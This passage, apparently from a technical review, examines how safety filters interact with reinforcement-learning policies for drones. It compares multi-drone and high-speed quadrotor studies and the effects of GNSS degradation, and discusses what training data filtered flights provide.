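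CBF-RL's poor results are limited evidence about the original method, which Yang and colleagues designed for single robots. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted it to teams and combined it with SAC. In the crowded scene, their version reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter on, so it had failed to learn the task.

Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer than full information, but the form of the inputs probably mattered more than the sensing range. The policies with local sensing used a different network, which receives the barrier value for each neighbour and obstacle directly. In one of their tests, this network still had no collisions in the crowded scene when its sensing range was unlimited.

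They also trained versions with parts of the method missing. All of them learned with three drones and flew without the filter.

| Training | Collisions, 3 drones | Collisions, 16 drones | Goals reached, 16 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Imitating the filter | 0.0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and imitation | 0.0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
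| Implicit Q-learning and imitation | 0.0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Most of the safety comes from imitating the filter. Implicit Q-learning alone greatly reduced collisions in the three-drone team, but when the policy also imitated the filter, implicit Q-learning made a difference only in the larger team. With 16 drones, doubling the weight on imitation cut the full method's collisions from 7.0% to 1.3% and left its share of goals reached unchanged.

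Policies trained with three drones and two obstacles also transferred well to larger teams. Teams of up to eight drones had no collisions. When twenty drones flew between random points, 3.3% of flights had a collision.

In the real flights, three or five Crazyflies moved at a fixed height among stacks of buckets or virtual obstacles. Cameras tracked their motion, and a laptop ran the policy for each drone. The team scaled down the arena and halved the pace, so the drones flew at no more than about 0.4 m/s in each direction. Seventeen of the 18 flights ended without contact, including both flights with five drones. In the remaining flight, the policy steered two drones into each other in a narrow opening. One collision in 18 flights is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24%.

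### Drones that keep the filter on

There is less reason to remove the filter from a single drone. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor with a depth camera through obstacle courses and a forest at up to 7.5 m/s. The filter took only 0.09 milliseconds per command. They trained the policy in simulation without the filter, penalizing collisions and unsafe approaches, and added the filter for deployment. The policy was therefore trained on the consequences of its own commands, so aliasing couldn't arise.

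In simulated scenes it hadn't seen before, the policy completed this share of 400 flights at each speed:

| Target speed | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

In complex simulated scenes, the filter changed 13% of the commands. It helped at every speed, but more than half the flights at 9 m/s still failed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe the filtered commands as provably safe, but the proof covers only the nearest obstacle point the camera can see, and the quadratic program doesn't limit acceleration. Stopping from 9 m/s within three metres requires a deceleration of 13.5 m/s², which the drone may not be able to deliver. Some of the failed flights got stuck without crashing. They also report four failures in 120 real indoor flights at 3 to 7 m/s, three of them at the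 highest speed.

A filter can also fail when the drone's position estimate is wrong. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones that adjust their speed to stay at least 100 metres apart while satellite positioning is unreliable. A barrier filter on the drones' commands brought no measurable benefit, even though it assumed the worst positions within a chosen error. Giving those worst-case positions to the policy instead, without filtering its commands, cut violations of the 100-metre limit from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run.

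Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter looking only one second ahead and disrupting avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. Their filter could choose only between slowing down, holding speed and speeding up, so a filter with finer control might have done better. Using worst-case positions also raised violations from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when positioning was accurate.

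### Logs made only of safe flights

The drones in the Crazyflie study generated new data throughout training, over 300,000 simulated time steps for a team of three, so the study doesn't test learning from old logs. Most of the commands were the current policy's proposals after correction by the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues trained the drones entirely in simulation, where collisions wouldn't have damaged anything, so the study supports the idea of training real drones behind a filter but doesn't test it.

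This study is still the closest available evidence on what happens when a policy learns from collision-free flights. Implicit Q-learning was designed to learn from fixed recordings, but when its only examples were the filter's corrected commands, the resulting policy led to collisions in 8% of flights with three drones and in every flight with 16. A policy trained on a delivery company's log would probably do worse, because those flights are less varied.

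Other researchers deliberately keep dangerous moments in their data. *FAITH* (2026) retains earlier unsafe and borderline transitions so that its filter doesn't forget them as the policy improves. *SaferSAC* (Su and Zhu, 2026) gives a simulated drone a separate memory for collisions and for moments within eight metres of an obstacle. Both methods need data from a learner that has already been in danger, which is easy to collect in a simulator.

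An operator whose drones already fly with a safety filter can at least record each command before and after the filter corrects it. The executed command belongs in the training data, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a critic trained on the proposed command credits outcomes to actions the drone never took. The two commands differ at the moments when the drone was closest to danger.

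Artificial near-collisions can supply the remaining data only for hazards that someone can describe in a formula, such as flying too close to a wall or another drone. For pedestrians and radio dropouts, the operator needs recordings of real close calls.
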